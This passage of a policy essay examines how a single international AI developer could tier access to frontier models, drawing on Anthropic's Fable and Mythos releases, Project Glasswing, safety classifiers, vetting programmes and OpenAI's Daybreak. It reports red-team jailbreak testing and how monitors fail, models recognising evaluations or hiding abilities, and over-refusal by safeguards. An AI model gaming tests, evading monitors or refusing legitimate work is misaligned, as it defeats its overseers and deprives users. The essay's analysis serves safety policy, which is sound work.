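A ceiling on capability is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the rest of the argument. If the only danger were misuse, the developer could always compensate for more capability with fewer users and closer supervision, down to ten trusted people in a locked room. An absolute limit is justified only if some systems would be dangerous whoever used them, because nobody could control them. Barring all outside users from such a system wouldn't be enough, since the developer's own staff would still be running it. Toh and Jain do say that systems above the ceiling shouldn't be built, and a sole developer needs that rule. It has to apply the ceiling before training,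 and to its own staff, because by the time anyone assigns tiers, the dangerous system already exists.

They also recommend that an independent body assign the tiers. This would be especially valuable for a sole developer, which would otherwise be judging whether its own safeguards were good enough to allow more access while its member states pressed for it.

### One model under two names

The current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they are the same underlying model and that both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They differ in what the user may do, and Anthropic doesn't use price to keep people away from the dangerous functions.

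Anyone on a paid plan can use Fable 5.2, and developers can reach it through an API. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos is for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, who apply through separate verification programmes. By default, Anthropic keeps data from users of both versions for 30 days for safety monitoring, although some customers can avoid this.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides the security work further, into Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Put together with the public terms, the result is close to the list of functions that a sole developer would need:

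| Function | Public, through Fable | Vetted users, through Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, finance, translation | Yes | Yes |
| Everyday questions about health and biology | Yes, with occasional false alarms | Yes |
| Finding flaws in source code | Yes, since version 5.1 | Yes |
| Analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Often goes to a weaker model | Defense Access, including for individuals |
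| Writing attacks, breaking into systems with permission | Goes to a weaker model | Red Team Access, organisations only |
| Attack tests on power grids or flight systems | Goes to a weaker model | Specialized Access, after a review with the US government |
| Professional virology, toxicology and drug design | Goes to a weaker model | Life sciences programme |
| Extortion, mass destruction of data, election interference | No | No |

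The last row lists things that no user may do, however well vetted. This is a more practical ceiling than C_max because applying it doesn't require measuring the capability of the whole system.

Several functions have already moved between tiers. On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the gain was for people with ordinary questions, such as what a blood test means. The public gained the ability to look for software flaws on 1 September, the date that Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives for version 5.1. Anthropic had treated writing an attack that exploits a flaw as a separate capability, and did not release it.

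This distinction is useful but imperfect, because a criminal can find a flaw with Fable and then write the attack by hand or with another model. Anthropic reduces the danger by continuing to block searches for flaws in *binaries*, the compiled form in which companies usually ship their software. People who are protecting their own programs normally have the source code, while an outsider often has only the binary. The block doesn't help with open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

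The test scores show why a tier should be assigned to a function rather than a model's name. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that anyone can buy, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Only those safeguards kept the ability out of public hands. A developer that put "Mythos" in the top tier and "Opus" in the bottom one would have given the lower tier to the model that scored higher on this test. The model that takes over when a classifier blocks a request should also be chosen by function. For hacking requests, Anthropic still uses the much older Opus 4.8.

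### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic offered its first model with Mythos-level abilities, Mythos Preview, at first only to selected defenders of important software, under the name Project Glasswing. The argument for giving defenders access first is that they need the same skill as attackers, and attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have already fixed. If defenders have the model to themselves for a few months, there should be fewer flaws left to attack when others catch up.

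The head start has to last until most people have installed the repairs, which is the slowest step in fixing a flaw. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in Windows. Software companies usually disclose a flaw when they publish the repair, so anyone with a similar model could soon attack every computer without the repair installed. A hospital with old equipment could take many months to install it.

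The argument is weaker for biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching software. Giving vaccine researchers early access is still worthwhile, but it wouldn't make it safe to open the same capability to everyone a few months later.

Many governments defend their own networks and break into other people's, sometimes using the same staff. If an international developer gave every member's cyber agency early access to a model, it would also give them all a better way to attack non-members and perhaps each other. It could reduce this risk by restricting the model itself to a smaller group and sharing the results, such as a list of flaws and fixes, with everyone who uses the affected software.

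OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it announced the model and published a small version, but held back the full one for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published three larger versions over the next nine months, ending in November with the full model, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but each step permanently put another set of weights on the internet. A developer that hosts its model can reverse a step, so it can learn from the release itself as well as from earlier study.

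By 2026, staged releases had become common for powerful models. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6, and Axios reports that the company gives unrestricted access to its best hacking models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners. A US executive order of June 2026 set up government reviews of up to 30 days. The framework is voluntary, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes.

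Thirty days is enough to run a good set of tests, but probably too short to learn how safeguards work in daily use. Anthropic took 59 days from the launch of Fable 5 to narrow its biology safeguards and 84 days to let the public search for flaws. A sole developer could wait for this kind of evidence. It should also make the review compulsory and not let a function open automatically because the reviewers run out of time.

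### What should open a capability, or close it

Anthropic made wider release conditional on having strong enough safeguards. In early June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and described the new safeguards as robust enough for general use. The engineers may simply have finished their work, but member states could not check a standard that a developer can fail and then pass within days on its own judgement.

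It published substantial evidence for Fable 5. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. One partner made harmful requests using 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable didn't comply with any of the requests. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first attempt.

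A little arithmetic shows how far such a result can be trusted. Suppose testers would find a universal jailbreak at a steady rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is

e^(−1000r)

which is 5% when r = 0.003. So the result doesn't rule out a rate of one success every 330 hours or so, which forty people could put in during a single working day. Real testers vary in skill and don't work at a constant rate, but the general point holds. Once a model is public, attackers will soon spend more hours on it than the testers did.

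Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it can catch them before people use them widely. This suggests that a sole developer would do better to judge a safeguard by how long it takes to break and how quickly monitors notice the break. A safeguard that fails after a month is acceptable if the developer notices within an hour and an hour's misuse can't do much damage. The damage from an hour's misuse may well be small for fraud, but not for instructions for a pathogen.

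The developer could write its standards down in advance, along these lines:

| Evidence that should open a function to a wider tier | Evidence that should close it again |
|---|---|
| Outside attackers need much longer to break the safeguards than the monitors need to notice | Someone finds a break that works on most requests |
| Vetted users have worked with it for months, and their records show few attempts at misuse | Records show that users are combining permitted functions to do a forbidden one |
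| Defenders have repaired the serious flaws it found, and users have installed the repairs | A new tool or technique makes the function much more powerful than it was in the tests |
| People can already do the same thing with legal models below the training limit | An incident causes serious harm, or nearly does |

Opening a function should require all the evidence that applies, except that the last item may be enough alone, since a restriction achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. One credible sign should be enough to close a function, because keeping it shut for an extra month causes delay and annoyance, whereas leaving it open for an extra day may cause irreversible harm.

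Closing also has to be quick. A supermajority like the one in Forethought's plan is reasonable for opening a function, but a security team that has just found a jailbreak can't wait for a vote. The staff on duty should be able to close a function at once, and the independent body should decide within a few days whether to keep it closed. Closing one function is much less disruptive than suspending a customer. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request, the user still gets an answer from a weaker model and can continue with other work.

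### When the tests are wrong

Everything so far relies on tests, and one good reason to doubt them is that capabilities can jump. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the company's next risk threshold for biology, but doubts that Anthropic's tests would warn of a sudden leap.

Scores have moved quickly. On the cybersecurity test above, Mythos rose from 61.7% to 76.3% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, released ten weeks apart. On a robotics simulation, Fable rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. If Anthropic had treated 75% on the cybersecurity test as the danger line, version 5.1 would have looked comfortably safe and version 5.2 would have crossed it.

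Testing every new version from scratch, and never letting it inherit its predecessor's tier, would catch a jump like that one. It wouldn't catch a jump in a skill that isn't on the list, or an improvement that users make later with better tools. The developer therefore needs a margin. If s is the score, d is the danger line and m is the margin, it should open a function only when

s + m < d

Nobody can calculate m exactly, but a reasonable starting point is the largest recent rise on that test, about 15 points here. For a new kind of skill with no past scores, even 35 points might be too few, judging by the robotics result. In such cases it's simpler to restrict the whole area first and narrow the restriction later, as Anthropic did with biology.

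A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to excuse its own actions by reasoning that it was in a simulation or an evaluation, so at least the older model sometimes reasoned this way. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently with customers, and one that hides an ability will get a misleadingly low score.

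A bad test result should count for more than a good one, because a model that shows a dangerous skill even once has that skill, whereas a failure to show it proves much less. Staged release helps because the first few hundred vetted users give the model real work, and the developer can compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in the tests. A large difference would be grounds for stopping the release, even if it looked harmless.

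The developer can also limit what it sells to what it has tested. Anthropic said in September that its automated audit gave it less visibility into very long tasks and into several agents working together, both among the main attractions of its newest models. A sole developer with the same limitation could cap task length and the number of agents at the largest values its tests had covered, and raise the caps as the tests improved.

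Margins also restrict harmless uses, and this would hurt users more under a sole developer because they could not switch. When Fable sent many ordinary medical questions to a weaker model for two months, anyone who disliked this could try another company. The developer should therefore keep its widest margins for irreversible harms, above all those involving pathogens. Where it can detect misuse early and undo most of the damage, it can accept a much smaller margin and set an earlier review date.

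## Serving the public through an API

The four blueprints barely specify the terms of access for ordinary users. The services that AI companies already run are the best guide to how a public tier could work, because the companies have measured how well their safeguards stop misuse and how often they interfere with legitimate use.

### From sign-up to answer

A woman in Lusaka who wants to know what her blood test means would first need an account. A working phone number might be enough for ordinary questions, while riskier functions such as long-running agents might require proof of identity. These checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, or for one person to open thousands of accounts. They can also show which users are children. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra applies limits suited to under-18s more consistently than the previous model.

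Identity checks shut out people without documents and frighten those whose government might punish them for what they ask. A separate body could reduce both problems by confirming that a user is a real person with no other account, without giving the developer the user's name.

Each public account has a rate limit, say 200 requests a day. An individual user would probably never notice it, but a small business that automated its paperwork might reach it by midday. The limit stops people from collecting answers in bulk to train an imitation model, and keeps a few heavy users from slowing the service for everyone else.

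When she sends her question, filters check both it and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system built at Anthropic. The first filter checks every exchange, and it needs very little compute because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. It passes anything suspicious to a second filter, which is more accurate but needs more compute. Only the second filter can block the answer. The filters check the answer while the model is still writing it, and they check it in the context of the question because some harmful answers look innocent on their own.

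According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's earlier filtering system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The figures in the two papers imply that the new system adds roughly 1%. A sole developer could spend the difference on serving more people.

The model can also refuse harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled these requests better in the company's app, which gives the model written safety instructions, than through an API without them. A sole developer should therefore add such instructions to every public request, including those sent through third-party products.

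Next, the developer logs the exchange. Logs can reveal misuse that a single request would not, such as a series of harmless-looking questions that add up to a harmful plan. They also record what much of the world asks about its illnesses, marriages and politics. Anthropic's 30-day limit on keeping most such data is a reasonable starting point, but an international body would also need a rule against giving logs to member states that have no legitimate need for them.

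Finally, people review some of the flagged exchanges. They can recognise a toxicology student whom a filter has wrongly flagged as a poisoner, but they are slow, and the student may not like a stranger reading her questions. The developer can also take milder steps than a ban. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A user flagged by mistake, though, could get a worse service for months and never find out why.

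Users should at least know when a safeguard has changed their answer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with some safeguards that changed answers without notice. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to limit the model's help with building other frontier language models. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that two days later Anthropic admitted making the "wrong tradeoff" and began telling users when it sent a flagged request to a weaker model, and why. A sole developer would have a stronger case than Anthropic for blocking help with illegal training runs, but that wouldn't justify hiding the block, because someone who unknowingly gets a degraded answer may act on it.

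### How often the safeguards get it right

These are some of the rates that companies have measured:

| Safeguard | Result against misuse | Effect on harmless use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier filters | 13 serious breaks in 695,000 requests from hired attackers | 0.38% more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations |
| Two-stage filters, first version | 5 serious breaks in 569,000 such requests | Second stage set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats |
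| Two-stage filters, final version | No method got full answers to all eight test questions in over 1,700 hours | Flagged 0.05% of real traffic |
| OpenAI's monitor for biology and chemistry | Blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulations | Blank |

The first three results against misuse come from Cunningham and colleagues, and the last from AI CERTs, which warns that real attackers may do better than the simulated ones. With substantial effort, expert testers working outside the main programme eventually broke the first two-stage version completely.

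The layers protect much better together than separately. The first two-stage version had about one serious break per 114,000 requests. At 200 requests a day, a single account would need about 19 months to send that many. Someone with 500 accounts could send them in little more than a day, which is a good reason for the identity check.

A wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but it looks different for a service that most of the world uses. Suppose people send a billion requests a day, and one in 100,000 is seriously malicious. A filter that caught 98.7% of these and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the rest would produce

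9,870 correct flags + about 500,000 false ones

so only about 2% of flagged requests would be malicious. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each, the developer would have to employ more than 5,000 people to do nothing else. It would do better to have software group the flags by account and give reviewers only the accounts with a worrying pattern. A chemistry teacher with one flag in a year would then never come to anyone's attention.

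False alarms also affect some fields much more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with its safeguards on. Those safeguards were much broader than the filters behind the 0.05% figure, and Anthropic has since narrowed the biology ones. Programmers were affected less. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on a programming test to its cybersecurity filters, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. An average refusal rate would hide nearly all of this variation, so a developer should also publish rates by subject and profession.

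Tightening a model's own refusals involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. The trade-off can be reduced, however. OpenAI says that Astra improved on its predecessor in both respects, and the two-stage filters became harder to break while refusing fewer requests.

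### What the public could gain

The public probably has the most to gain in medicine. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Most medical AI takes in all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, but MAI-DxO works more like a doctor (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). It simulates a panel of experts who decide what to ask the patient, order tests, consider the results and change their minds.

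The hardest cases came from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers turned 304 published cases into simulated encounters, in which the doctor or AI had to choose each question and test and decide when to commit to a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

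| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money still got 81% of the very hard cases right.

People can benefit from a system like this without having the model's weights. The 2025 version of MAI-DxO ran on off-the-shelf models and got its advantage from how it coordinated them. A health ministry could similarly build a diagnostic service on a sole developer's API.

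The comparison somewhat favors the AI. All the cases were simulated, so the study can't show whether patients would get better treatment or live longer. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally send a difficult case to specialists. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on experiments that tested an OpenAI model, partly on the records of real emergency department patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, and in one case correctly suspected that lupus was causing a patient's symptoms. But doctors and nurses had written those records. The woman in Lusaka would have to decide for herself which symptoms to mention, and she might leave out the important one.

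### What a malicious novice could gain

The most direct evidence about danger comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

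For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences, which novices had trouble noticing.

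This is only partly reassuring. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs that AI helped. The AI group did better on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

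The result is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and newer ones make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back. People are also getting better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that Fable 5 could give malicious users capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A sole developer's models would presumably be even more capable.

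In other ways, the trial may overstate the risk, because a public service would have its filters on and a real attacker would have to obtain materials and equip a laboratory. The trial also does not cover trained biologists, who may gain much more from AI than novices because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The filters for pathogens therefore need to be strict even if AI turns out to be little use to novices.

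The rate limit would have made no difference, because participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, about as many as someone planning a holiday. Against a slow, careful project, the developer has to rely on its filters and logs.

The trial also casts some doubt on the medical benefits. If novices in a laboratory can't extract the information a model contains, patients at home may not be able to either. A system that asks the questions itself, as MAI-DxO does, is a promising solution in medicine. But the same design could make a model more helpful to a would-be attacker, so filters should be retested whenever the developer makes a model easier to use.

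### Direct service or national operators

Belfield's second route, in which a licensed national body supplies the model in its own country, has advantages for the public. A Zambian operator would know which medicines local clinics stock, take payment by mobile phone and answer complaints in Bemba. It could also keep the service within national law, for example on gambling advice or the minimum age for users.

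But the API would also be a very effective tool for censorship. An operator could block questions about a massacre, slant answers about the opposition or report users to the police. The operator could also withhold the service from a region it considered troublesome and blame a technical fault. Users might not notice a censored answer, since it can read as smoothly as an honest one.

Direct service also depends on a government, the one where the developer keeps its computers. In *A Eulogy for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Olang' (2026) describes losing access to both models in Nairobi on 12 June, when the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Fable 5 returned in July. The order applied only to those two models, so Olang' could still use a rival company's. An equivalent order to a sole developer would leave everyone abroad without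 any frontier model.

The best arrangement is probably to have national operators but also let users get access directly from the developer. The operator would handle language, payment and support, while the developer kept the model and the core filters on its own computers. An operator could add restrictions required by local law, provided it published them and labelled the resulting refusals as its own. The developer could check compliance by sending the same questions through both routes and comparing the answers. It would also need a stable code for each user, with no name attached, to stop somebody banned in one country from signing up in another.

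A determined government could still block the direct route at its borders, and its citizens are the ones who need that route most. The treaty could allow a country to run a national operator only if it keeps the direct route open, but enforcing that condition by cutting off the country would hurt the people the condition was meant to help.

### A personal allotment or a price

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in May 2024 that everyone might one day receive "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes his idea that each person would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, resell or donate. TechSpot notes that he gave no further detail. Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely* (2025) reports that in February 2025 he raised the idea of a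 "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI.

A rough calculation shows what this might cost. Suppose each person may ask 20 questions a day, with 500 tokens in each question and 500 in each answer. At Fable 5.2's public prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, that comes to

10,000 × $8/1,000,000 + 10,000 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.48 a day

or about $175 a year. For eight billion people the bill would be $1.4 trillion a year. Prices include a profit margin and many people would use less than their share, so the true cost would be lower, but it would still be enormous. Five questions a day would cost a quarter as much. The developer could also answer easy questions with a cheaper model and save its best one for those that need it.

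Selling access is much simpler. The revenue pays for the computers, and people who value the service most will buy the most. But a monopoly can charge more than its costs, and even a fair price would exclude many of the people who have the most to gain because they lack a doctor or a lawyer.

It therefore seems best to guarantee everyone a modest allotment and sell the rest at a published price close to cost, within each member state's share of capacity. The allotment should belong to the person and work on both routes, so that a national operator that censored its users would lose those users and the revenue they bring.

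Resale is the most troublesome part of Altman's idea. If people could sell their allotments, a buyer could gather thousands of them without revealing who was using the model. This would defeat the rate limit and the identity check. It would also raise costs, since people would sell allotments they would otherwise leave unused. But a family short of food would reasonably prefer the money, and a ban on resale would deny them that choice. The developer could offer to buy back unused allotments at a fixed price, and let people donate them to vetted projects such as cancer research.

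### Having no second supplier

Competition protects honest users from bad filters. Suppose three companies each wrongly refuse 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all three refuse the same request is

0.01³ = one in a million

With a sole developer, it is one in a hundred. Smaller models below the training limit would still be available, but they might not be able to do the task.

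Competition also helps attackers, who need only the weakest filter. If each company has a 5% chance of letting a particular attack through, the chance that at least one of the three does so is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A sole developer would cut this to 5%. Companies' filters probably make many of the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller than calculated here. But every refusal would still be closer to final under a monopoly, whether the user is a patient or a poisoner.

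The developer could recover some of the lost protection by building two filters separately, with different staff and training data. Where mistakes are reversible, it could refuse a request only if both filters flagged it. For requests involving pathogens, a flag from either would be enough. People who were still refused would need to be able to appeal to a human.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends Fable 5's wrongful refusals because the alternative was to give users the weaker model all the time, instead of about 5% of the time. That was a good argument in June, but a monopoly could keep making it for ten years without losing customers to a competitor. An outside body could apply some of the pressure that competitors would by keeping a large, secret collection of harmless questions from nurses, farmers, chemists and others, and publishing how many the developer refused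 each month.

A badly drafted rule could also affect users worldwide at once. If a new filter mistook questions about insulin for questions about poison, diabetics everywhere would lose the service. The developer should therefore try each new restriction on a random 1% of users for a few days and check for a jump in refusals before extending it to the rest. Emergency closures can't wait that long, but the developer could test them on a sample of past requests within minutes and have an on-call doctor review the blocked requests.

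## Giving firms and essential services vetted access

Some organisations need help that the publicly available service would rightly refuse. A water company may want to know whether an intruder could change the amount of chlorine in the supply, and a good way to find out is to have a model attempt it on a test system. Vetted access would allow this. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes of this kind and have published their rules, which a sole developer could use as a starting point.

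### The vetting procedure

Anthropic accepts one application per organisation, and an administrator of the organisation's account has to submit it. Approval doesn't extend to the organisation's other accounts. The applicant shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, and the organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic's published requirements don't include details of who owns the organisation. A sole developer should ask for these, since a hostile government could buy a small security firm with a good record.

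The applicant then describes its work. A *red team*, which attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points, must also confirm that somebody with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

The checks get stricter as the functions get more dangerous:

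| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also proof of competence, such as a testing accreditation or certified staff | Also authority to test critical systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security | A second proof of identity besides the password; API keys (passwords that programs use) replaced weekly | Also logins that resist phishing, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound connections, background checks on staff | Also single sign-on and protection against malware |
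| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Organisations only have to declare that they have the required security controls. This is quick, but a firm with careless security may not realise it. A sole developer could rely on declarations at the lowest access level and inspect a random sample of firms at higher levels.

After approving an applicant, Anthropic relaxes only the safeguards for the applicant's field. OpenAI leaves its relaxed mode off until an administrator enables it, and its coding app has a separate switch for each user. An engineer approved for security work who spends most of the week on the company website can therefore keep the ordinary safeguards on most of the time.

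Anthropic's software flags items in its records of vetted use, and by default people review some of those items. The records are dangerous because they may include a list of a power company's unrepaired flaws. A sole developer would hold such lists for much of the world. Anthropic is preparing to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control, and an international body should probably make that standard for essential services.

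Access under Anthropic's rules has no expiry date, though the company can narrow or withdraw it after seeing activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's contract requires customers to report any important change to the information in their application, but a new owner with bad intentions would be unlikely to do so. An annual renewal would ensure that customers are checked again. Essential services should keep their access during the review, so that a hospital doesn't lose its defences because an administrator missed an email.

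Finally, the developer must decide whether a vetted firm may pass its access on. Anthropic requires separate approval for each product or service. It accepts managed services, in which the firm's own staff use the model and the customer receives only the finished work. It also accepts some products that run the model for a fixed defensive task without letting customers direct it. It doesn't yet accept products in which customers write their own prompts. This limit is sensible because customers who could prompt the model freely would have the firm's access without being vetted themselves.

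### How many applicants the checks would get wrong

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 5,000 organisations apply and 0.2% of them, or 10, are malicious. The checks catch 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject 5% of the honest ones:

malicious applicants admitted = 10 × 0.10 = 1

honest applicants turned away = 4,990 × 0.05 ≈ 250

The developer would turn away about 28 honest organisations for every malicious one it stopped. That ratio might be acceptable for the ability to write attacks on power grids, but it would be too high for malware analysis, because some of the 250 organisations turned away would be hospitals and water companies that then stayed easier to attack.

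Letting people try again helps both groups. Anthropic allows a rejected applicant to reapply after seven days. If a malicious applicant had an independent 10% chance each time, its chance of getting in within ten attempts would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

so six or seven of the ten would probably be inside after about ten weeks. Real attempts aren't independent, because a forged certificate that fails once will often fail again. Even so, the developer should keep every rejected application and compare new ones with it.

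Honest applicants who are refused access would have no other developer to try. Besides the chance to reapply, they should at least get written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the vetting team.

### Project Glasswing

In the largest test of vetted access so far, Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. News reports often shorten the model's name to "Mythos", which makes it easy to confuse with its successor, Mythos 5.

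Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company didn't release the model to everyone. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it could often write the attacks without human help. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for good security. Anthropic's safeguards weren't ready, and the company planned to try new ones on a less dangerous model first.

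Its eleven outside launch partners were the nonprofit Linux Foundation and ten large American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many of these organisations were in sectors the first group had barely covered, such as water, power and healthcare.

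Anthropic looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked successfully. It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good way to use a small number of places, but a hospital that serves 200,000 people would never get one. The hospital would benefit only if its weak points were in software from a supplier on the list.

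A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws after about a month. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired.

It gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

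| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, some without a prior check | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported. The count was early, since the industry normally allows 90 days for repairs, and Anthropic may have missed some. But many maintainers are volunteers, and several asked the company to slow down. Giving more organisations a tool for finding flaws would achieve little if the same few people had to fix them all. A sole developer should therefore give maintainers access early and pay for people to help them.

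The partners' competitors had reason to complain about the choice of members. In April, Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have access "to avoid competitive distortions", as Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports. Three weeks later, banks in the euro area still had none, according to Reuters' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026), while large American banks were rushing to fix weaknesses the model had found in their systems. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the first EU agency to get access, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

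In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into Specialized Access, for which it reviews applicants together with the US government. A sole international developer could not let one member state help vet other members' banks and power companies. It would need its own reviewers, with national agencies supplying evidence about the firms they know.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware. Individuals may apply if they are adults with a paid plan, but they must prove their identity and log in with a physical security key. Daybreak Red covers attack testing and, with a few exceptions, is open only to organisations. OpenAI notes that a commercial contract doesn't guarantee admission to either level.

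The levels relax different safeguards. When OpenAI introduced them in August, Blue removed the filters around its general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model could still refuse because of its training. To reduce those refusals, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and offered it through Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of requests for advanced attack techniques that each version completed:

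| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of request, almost all the added danger comes with Red, so there is good reason for quick checks at Blue and slow ones above it. Many defenders would lose little by staying at Blue. On one test of finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Defenders who stay at Blue now lose more than they did then, however, because OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red.

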